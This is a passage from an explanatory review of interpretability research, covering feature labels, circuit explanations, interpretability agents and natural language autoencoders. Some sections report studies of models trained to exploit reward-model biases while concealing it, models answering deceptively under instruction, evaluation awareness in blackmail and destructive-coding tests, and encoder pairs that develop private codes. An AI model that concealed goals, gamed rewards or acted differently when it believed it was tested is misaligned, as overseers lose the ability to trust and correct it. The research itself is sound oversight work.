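| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 18.8% |

The training matters far more than the choice of model, but Qwen keeps a lead of about ten points over Llama. The researchers attribute the lead to privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internals to explain itself. Qwen may instead just be better at reading a vector written in its own format. A second task is evidence that format isn't the whole explanation, because it involves no vectors. The explainer sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and predicts what Qwen would answer without the hint. Trained Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and trained Llama 58.1%.

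Unlike a label, each of these explanations covers a single change to a single prompt. It is closer to a forecast than a description, which makes it easy to check, but an auditor would need a great many to learn what a unit does in general. Qwen also got a third of its predictions about its own activations wrong on short factual prompts.

### How often labels and effects agree

In general, we can't determine a unit's effect from its activations, even with unlimited text. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. Both units will have the same recorded relationship to the output, but changing the first won't affect it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove this more generally. If an intervention moves the model's state in a direction that never varies across the observed texts, the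 observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

Someone with access to the model can do better by using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each internal value. For small changes,

effect ≈ average of (change in the activation vector · gradient of the output)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with one from a linear regression of the output on each feature, using four models and setting one feature at a time to zero. The gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases where there was one, and the regression in 17–35%. The second figure is below half because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the regression looked only at the last token, where many of the features were never active.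 Regressions that averaged over all tokens avoided most of that problem but still overstated the effects. The gradient fails too when the push is large: at five times a feature's maximum activation, it was badly off for most features.

The same gap appears for truthfulness, a concept that matters to safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which SAE features are used by a probe, a simple classifier that reads truthfulness from a model's activations. They tested Gemma 2 9B while it was under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures switched the answer between "True" and "False" on 13% of statements, and removing 54 switched it on 27%. Removing the same number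 of features that only the probe relied on switched about 6%, and removing random ones switched 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts.

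Steering and ablation (setting a unit to zero) can also give different results, because other units may compensate for a missing one. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to, so they steered in both directions instead. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed 15 features that each responded to a particular name in GPT-2 small, and the model still picked the right name on 98% of prompts. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56), although this comes from a few features in one small model. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) ablated 300 features one at a time, chosen partly because they correlated with whether the model was right. On average, this changed the model's calibration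 error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

If ablating one unit changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the unit is idle. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, separately and then together. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three produced sentences with placeholders where the content should be in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random changes of about the same size.

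A feature's effect also depends on how strongly it is steered. One of the three features was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", and without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Amplifying the feature made them less frequent, and at the highest setting they disappeared. At a medium setting the model spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those texts were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model switch cleanly to speaking as "we". Such switches may be rare, since a search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent one, but many of those features already made the text degenerate at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

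These studies measure different things on different units, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of agreement between label, steering and ablation. But they all support the conclusion that a label written from activating examples needs a separate test before it is used to predict a unit's effect.

### What a two-part label would have to state

A label that covered both sides would give the inputs that activate the unit and the change in output that the unit causes. The second part also has to specify the intervention, because amplifying a unit and removing it can have unrelated effects. Three of the features discussed so far would need entries like these:

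| Feature | When it is active | What it causes | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1/3450, one-layer model | Arabic script, less reliably when the activation is weak | Better predictions of Arabic text | Setting it to zero makes them worse |
| "Primary", Gemma 2 | The word "primary" | Repetition of "school" | Strong amplification |
| "AI self-disclaimer", Qwen3-1.7B | Disclaimers about being an AI | Fewer disclaimers, and at medium strength a contemplative voice | Amplification at several strengths |

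A reader who guessed a feature's effect from its input label would be right about the Arabic feature, for which the two parts are nearly the same, but wrong about the other two.

Each entry should also give the strength of the intervention, the tokens it was applied to, and the result of changing related units at the same time. The description of when a unit is active and the description of what it does need separate checks on new kinds of text, because the first can remain true after the second has become false. When Munigety changed the wording of the prompts, the name features' effects weakened considerably even where their activation patterns persisted.

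## Telling a circuit as a story

Even a two-part label describes only one unit at a time, but a circuit description explains how several parts work together. The best-known example is the hand-written account of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" as the person John gave a drink to. It covers 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parallel parts that make up the attention layers. At each token, a head weights every token so far and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. According to the account, early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, middle heads steer later heads away from "John", and late heads called "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

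Separate labels for these heads would omit three claims: that the heads work in this order, that each group changes what the next one does, and that these heads are enough to produce the behaviour. The last claim is the boldest, because it implies that nothing else in the model matters much. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* breaks this claim into testable criteria: whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit has superfluous parts.

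In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write that the goal of such work is to find algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. Circuit stories usually simplify by giving several parts one name and leaving out parts with small effects.

### One name for several heads

A shared name can hide a lot of variation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a head in the small model Pythia-160M that an earlier study had called a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is far too often to be chance, so the name isn't arbitrary, but a reader who used it to predict where the head attends most would usually be wrong.

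They also tested whether heads with the same name are interchangeable. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between them. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

separation = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

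A value of 1 means the groups are perfectly distinct, and 0 means a head is no closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. In five published circuits, the experts' groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with −0.18 to −0.28 for random groups. The experts' names therefore reflect real similarities between heads, but heads that share a name are only a little more interchangeable than heads that don't. Some of the difference within groups may come from the test itself, since heads in different layers receive different inputs.

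### Copy suppression, 2023

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most carefully measured accounts of a circuit component, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Earlier researchers had called this head a "negative name mover" because it lowers the score of the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. McDougall and colleagues found that this is a special case of a more general behavior. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next token, which makes "war" more likely.

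To find out how much of the head's effect this story covers, they restricted the head to what the story describes:

1. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of that same token.
2. They kept this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
3. They measured the resulting KL divergence (the shift in next-token probabilities), averaged over web text. Call it *D*(story).
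4. They replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average and measured the divergence again. Call this *D*(removed).

The share explained is then

1 − *D*(story) ÷ *D*(removed) = 76.9%

Reducing the head to the behavior the story describes did 23.1% as much damage as removing it. The paper's appendices report how this figure changes under other measures and stricter tests.

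| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Main test | 76.9% |
| Main test, on the 1% of tokens where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Net change in prediction error | 82% |
| Size of the change in prediction error, in either direction | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the model's current predictions | 25% |
| The same, adding related words and two fitted numbers per vocabulary token | 61% |

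The net change looks better than the absolute change because errors in opposite directions cancel. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them.

The last two rows test whether the story explains when and how strongly the head suppresses a token. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain this exactly. The main test didn't require it, because it kept the head's own attention weights. When the researchers recomputed the weights from the simplest version of the story, most of the effect disappeared.

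The main test also preserved over 50% of the effect of many other heads, so part of the 76.9% probably doesn't depend on this story. Contrary to the story, the head often fails to suppress function words such as "of" and "the". In 42% of the cases examined, the token it attended to was among the ten it suppressed most but wasn't the most suppressed. That was usually a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name.

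The account also explains an interaction that separate labels would leave out. When the researchers removed the name movers, the model predicted the right name less strongly, so the head had less to suppress. This head and a similar one in the next layer accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation for the missing name movers. The idea of copy suppression has also been useful beyond this case. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a later reproducibility study, concludes that heads which promote factual answers over false statements in the prompt do so through general copy suppression.

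### Testing a story by swapping activations

McDougall and colleagues designed their test for one mechanism. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a general procedure for testing a story about a circuit. If the story is right, one can swap many of the network's internal values for values from other inputs without affecting its performance. The procedure makes all these swaps at once.

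Redwood Research illustrates it with a network that receives three numbers. Suppose the story is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either answer is yes. The third number and part C don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher can then make two kinds of swap:

1. Replace A's value with its value on (8, 0, 4). The first number is greater than 3 in both inputs, so the swap should make no difference.
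2. Replace C's value with its value on any input at all.

The program works backwards from the output, making both kinds of random swap wherever the story allows. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the swaps, where 100% is the normal network's performance and 0% is its performance when measured against shuffled answers.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The story was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The story recovered 88% of performance when it included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead included details for the third head, and 72% when it included both. The score fell because each added detail permits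 more swaps. A story in which everything matters would permit no swaps and score 100%, so a score means little unless the reader knows how specific the story was.

The method also showed that a popular account of "induction heads" is too simple. In that account, the heads continue repeated text by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, this version recovered just 35% of performance. To reach 86%, the researchers had to let the head compare three consecutive tokens, add further routes for information, and treat three earlier heads as special cases, which made the account much harder to retell in a sentence.

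Causal scrubbing permits a swap only when two inputs agree exactly on a property, so it suits yes-or-no properties better than continuous ones and needs a dataset that contains matching pairs. It can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also accept an incomplete story. If a researcher leaves out heads that work against a behaviour, such as the negative name movers, the remaining parts may seem to explain all of the model's performance when they don't. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the score most.

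Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that these results had persuaded the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and would rather judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they do on practical tasks. According to a reply in the same discussion, published accounts of how small networks perform modular arithmetic did quite well on the test.

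### Two accounts of the same networks

But researchers can disagree about the story even for toy networks. In one task, a network with a single hidden layer learns to combine permutations. Given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, it has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion.

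In Stander and colleagues' account, the network works with sets of permutations called cosets, such as all the permutations that put a given object in a given position. The first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron's input, depending on which coset it belongs to, and the second adds another of these values. The two values cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts, say, object 5 in position 1. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify the answer. Stander and colleagues supported the account with interventions, but found it took extensive work to understand why they and Chughtai's group had interpreted the same kind of network so differently.

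Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges them in the same way that its permutation rearranges the five objects. This partly unites the two accounts, because it connects the matrices with the facts about positions.

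To test the new account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program receives the network's weights and a formal version of the account, and its bound has to be valid even if the account is false. It builds an idealised network that behaves exactly as the account describes. For each pair of permutations, it then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network (*m*) and the most that the real network's deviations could reduce this lead (*e*). If

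*m* > *e*

the real network must get that pair right. The proved accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any understanding, so an account is useful only if it makes the proof shorter. For 45% of the networks they trained on this task, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time that checking every pair would take. They could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier accounts alone, though that doesn't prove it can't be done. For the other 55% of networks, the proven accuracy was below 95%, and the method can't show whether the account doesn't fit those networks or the proof's estimates are too cautious.

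Vague stories give weak bounds because a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the story leaves something open. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and the story omits ten neurons that can each change the lead by up to 1. Their effects may nearly cancel, but the proof has to allow for a change of 10, so it can't certify the answer. If the story includes the fact that the effects cancel to within 0.5, the proof can certify it. "The network uses cosets" may be true, but it gives no numbers for bounding *e*. Vagueness therefore lowers a story's score here, the opposite of its effect in causal scrubbing.

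### Features that don't act alone

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) describes how to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a single set of features to reconstruct many layers. The proof treats each feature separately and adds up the results. This would be exact if features never interacted, but they do. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If two features contribute 3 and −2, the neuron outputs 1. Treating the features separately gives outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The error of 2 comes from the interaction, and it would remain even if both features had perfect labels.

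These errors are still too large for a useful bound on a whole model, although the paper gets one for single feed-forward layers. It also measures how much performance drops when only the largest feature at each neuron is kept for each token. In the second layer of a small model that writes simple stories, the largest features alone kept about 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 63%. A stronger penalty reduced interactions further, but halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. An account that mentions only one feature per neuron is therefore far from sufficient for an ordinary crosscoder, and making the features easier to describe separately eventually reduces accuracy.

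### Grouping the features in an attribution graph

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which map the influence between features, to study a range of behaviours. Each graph covers a single prompt and can have hundreds of features even after pruning, so researchers group features with similar meanings into named "supernodes". Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a grouped graph has a "Texas" supernode between the question and the answer, "Austin".

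Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to describe and group the features in a graph. The model describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. They instruct it to group features according to the prompt, so Texas gets its own supernode while nearby southern states may share one, and to avoid groups for punctuation and common function words. Annotating a graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size.

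The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a supernode's description and had to pick out, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belonged to that supernode. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for groups the pipeline made from the top 50 features, compared with 22.1% for random groups. This test favours the pipeline, which had formed its groups by reading such descriptions. On a second test, which used activating texts instead, human and pipeline groups both scored about 82%. Neither test shows whether a group does what the story implies.

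Patel and colleagues checked this for 100 questions about capitals. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. It missed relevant features in two, and the pruned graph for the last question contained no relevant features. Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, which is much better evidence than the supernodes' names.

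In arithmetic, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew was there. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and token position and the connections between features, so it can't use the order and interactions that distinguish a circuit from a list of labels. Most features are left out of the story too, since of the roughly 585 per graph that remained after pruning, the human annotators had grouped about 34 and the full pipeline grouped about 208.

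Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia snippets and had another model choose ten for them to read. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated features about rivers before the model wrote "Fork", and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common river name, so these features might just help predict "Fork". The researchers present such graphs as a source of hypotheses, and testing this hypothesis would require an intervention.

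### Agents that write circuit explanations

Language models can also work as agents that design and run such interventions. Haklay and colleagues built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those in six published circuit analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results to read. The comparison was also flawed because Claude, when asked directly, could recite the circuit for the Mary and John task from memory, down to the layer and number of individual heads. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect this. Memory didn't fully explain the scores, which fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental evidence with noise.

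In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small circuits built from known programs to reduce the risk of memorised answers. Their agent observes each component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening. Two judge models scored the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower score. People rated the test plans for a sample of 17 components.

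| Model running the agent | Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | Overall task identified | Soundness of test plans (0–2) | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

Newer models have overtaken all four, and some of the failures were programming errors that a model better at coding would avoid. The gap between the second and third columns may last longer. The three stronger agents were better at identifying what a circuit does than at explaining its parts, and they could infer much about the task from the example inputs and outputs they received. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the quality of the descriptions fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the score came from explanations that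 the agent could write without testing them. On a subset of 31 tasks, Claude Code, a general coding agent, identified as many as the specialised agent, but it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 and never loaded it in four.

Khan and colleagues also had three of the models describe the ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct, compared with six and three for GPT-5.4. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause.

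## Training a model to describe its activations

The explainers so far, human or machine, have worked from evidence about a unit or a circuit, such as the texts that activate it or the results of interventions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns the activation vector for one token at one layer directly into a few short paragraphs of English. Its description covers the whole vector at a single moment, whereas a label describes one unit across many inputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and released trained versions for several open models. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently arrived at a similar method.

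Training a model to describe its activations is hard because researchers don't know what an activation vector contains, so they have no correct descriptions for the model to imitate. Instead, they use one model to turn the vector into text and another to turn the text back into a vector. They count it as a success if the new vector closely matches the original.

### From a vector to text and back

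Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to read. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers rescale the activation and insert it at one position in the prompt, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It takes the description as input and outputs an estimate of the original vector through a simple learned formula. It is not given the vector or the text that the target model was reading.

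At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because the target model never had to read one of its own mid-network activations as if it were a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start (steps 1 to 3) before the round trip takes over:

1. Cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the target model's activation on the last token.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point, by listing the four or five features a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next.
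3. Train the verbalizer to write the summary when given the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation when given the summary.
4. Take new activations, have the verbalizer describe them, and reward it according to how close the reconstructor's guesses come. This is reinforcement learning, so it needs no model answers.
5. Train the reconstructor to make better guesses from the same descriptions, and go back to step 4.

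If *h* is an activation and *ĥ* its reconstruction, steps 4 and 5 both reduce

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector, so the loss is a squared distance. (The researchers first scale every activation to length 1.) They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Someone who guessed the mean every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

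The warm start typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

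The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The warm start, along with a penalty for straying too far from the style it taught, keeps the descriptions in readable English. But during the warm start, the verbalizer also learned what to write about from another model's guesses at what a model might be processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

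### What improves during training and what doesn't

The researchers used five tasks with known answers to test whether descriptions of three Claude models' activations became more informative as FVE rose. Scores improved on every task, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the descriptions improved during training, but not that an NLA adds anything to reading the text.

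The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a hidden code in which, say, the order of the paragraphs carries information that no human reader would notice. The researchers also tested for this by changing the descriptions while keeping their meaning, and measuring the effect on FVE. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, as expected, because it removes information.

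A substantial share of the descriptions' claims about the text were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. In one case, the target model was processing a couplet about a man and a carrot, and the NLA's description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the couplet. The quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

To see which claims in the descriptions were reliable, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable ones and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description gave the correct subject but also named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Like this one, most false claims were related to the text. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more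 likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, therefore advises reading descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims.

Outside researchers found a less favourable trend when they trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). They had a judge model split each description into claims and compute its assertion risk, the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. Assertion risk and writing defects both rose with FVE. An index combining the two had correlations with FVE of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models.

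For the four NLAs that Anthropic released, assertion risk ranged from 76% to 93%. One source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These figures include claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out, so the share of false claims is lower. The descriptions were still informative enough for the judge, given nothing else, to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

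The rate may have stayed flat in one case and risen in the other because the models, the judges or the definition of a false claim differed. More training on reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either case.

### Investigations that used NLAs

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, which was the only obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer early and persistently, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

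This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from slight cues. It may have learned this from faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples, which would be evidence even if the descriptions had been lucky guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. It was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it did so. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent won if it discovered the common cause of the model's odd behaviours. According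 to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

The improvement is large, though the agents still failed more than four times in five. The NLA helped them find the cause of the odd behaviours, but not many more of the behaviours themselves. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without it. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained the invented study, and it might have mentioned the study without finding it in the activation. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models, which suggests that the activation did matter.

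A third use is detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude. It fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards representing a test.

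The measure also misses some suspicion. In a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA's descriptions indicated suspicion. Even descriptions for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

### Why a false description can reconstruct perfectly

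Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the round trip tests the wrong thing. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A description earns its score only through the vector that the reconstructor builds from it.
2. To lead to the right vector, a description has to pick out which activation it is about. It doesn't have to state correctly what that activation does in the model.
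3. A description can pick something out and still make false statements about it. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find the right person, yet be wrong about what that person did.
4. So a good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it describes the activation truly.

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose it has only two activations, (1, 0) after a recipe and (0, 1) after a refusal, and uses them only to choose the next word. The verbalizer describes them as "a recipe, and the model is hiding something" and "a refusal, and the model is afraid". The reconstructor outputs (1, 0) whenever it reads "recipe" and (0, 1) whenever it reads "refusal". The mean activation is (0.5, 0.5), which is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each activation, and the reconstruction error is 0. Therefore

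FVE = 1 − 0 ÷ 0.5 = 1

Half of each description is false, because this model has nothing to hide and no fear, but both descriptions get the maximum score of 1. Deleting the false halves or replacing them with true statements would not change the score.

A description can even be entirely false. If the verbalizer wrote "refusal" for recipes and "recipe" for refusals, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, FVE would still be 1. Translating the descriptions into French might not reveal the swap, since the reconstructor could swap the French words back too. The warm start makes such an obvious swap unlikely in a large NLA, because both models start with the ordinary meanings of words.

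Šekrst and Geld divide a description into an identifying clause, which picks out an activation, and a characterizing clause, which describes the activation's role. Their example describes a state that is active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the words "sorry" and "unfortunately". If the claim about softening bad news also changes the reconstruction, training rewards it for moving the vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

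They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. The experiments with realistic prompts and steering show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. Describing that state as the model's belief that it is being tested goes beyond this evidence, because a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked, or whether it had the format of a benchmark, would have responded to the changes in the same way.

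Researchers are usually advised to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best where the tool is least needed. Researchers could look for faulty training examples to check a description, but when a production model is suspected of having a hidden goal, nobody has a record of that goal to compare with the description.

### Telling true descriptions from near copies

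Two experiments tested how far this actually happens in released NLAs. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. The test gave the reconstructor two descriptions of an activation and counted whichever produced the closer reconstruction as its choice.

The reconstructor chose the correct description over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. In a harder task, it matched a description to the correct one of 40 activations 95% of the time.

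Another model then altered the descriptions slightly so that each altered version contained one false claim. In one case it changed a single word, so that a user's question about trademark law became one about copyright law. The original scored higher with the reconstructor in only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The altered descriptions were about as good as the originals for picking out the right activation from 40.

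The angles between vectors show why. The reconstructor's output is already about 22 degrees from the true activation, and the table gives how much each kind of change adds to this error on average.

| Change to the description | Added error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in other words therefore did more damage than a false description in nearly the same words.

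In this test, Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but Lek and colleagues measured an assertion risk of 92.6% for the released NLA for the same model. If many of the original claims were already wrong, some comparisons were between two false claims, and one would expect a result near 50%. The altered claims also concerned only the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check, and the experiment doesn't show whether the reconstructor would do better or worse on them.

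In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) avoided the assumption by testing whether the reconstruction depends on a claim at all. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for the same Qwen model, changed each to a false alternative, and counted the claim as grounded if the reconstruction became noticeably worse. Only about 2% were grounded. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the reconstruction intact, while masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score comes mainly from the gist of a description.

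The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time. The activation is also part of the problem, since a probe trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist. The verbalizer has learned to write detailed descriptions, even though it can't accurately report details that the vector no longer contains.

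In artificial settings, the verbalizer and reconstructor do develop private codes. Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer came to use false wording that the reconstructor depended on. In one marketplace run, the code used a detail that the target model had not yet read. Dingeto confirmed these were private conventions by switching to a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer. The false wording then lost most of its effect on the reconstruction, while true claims kept theirs.

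Codes of this kind have not shown up in the released NLA for Qwen. Denamganaï found that the median rewrite by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one from another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. As in the toy example, though, rewriting the descriptions can't rule out that some words have shifted in meaning.

### What edited and deleted text can show

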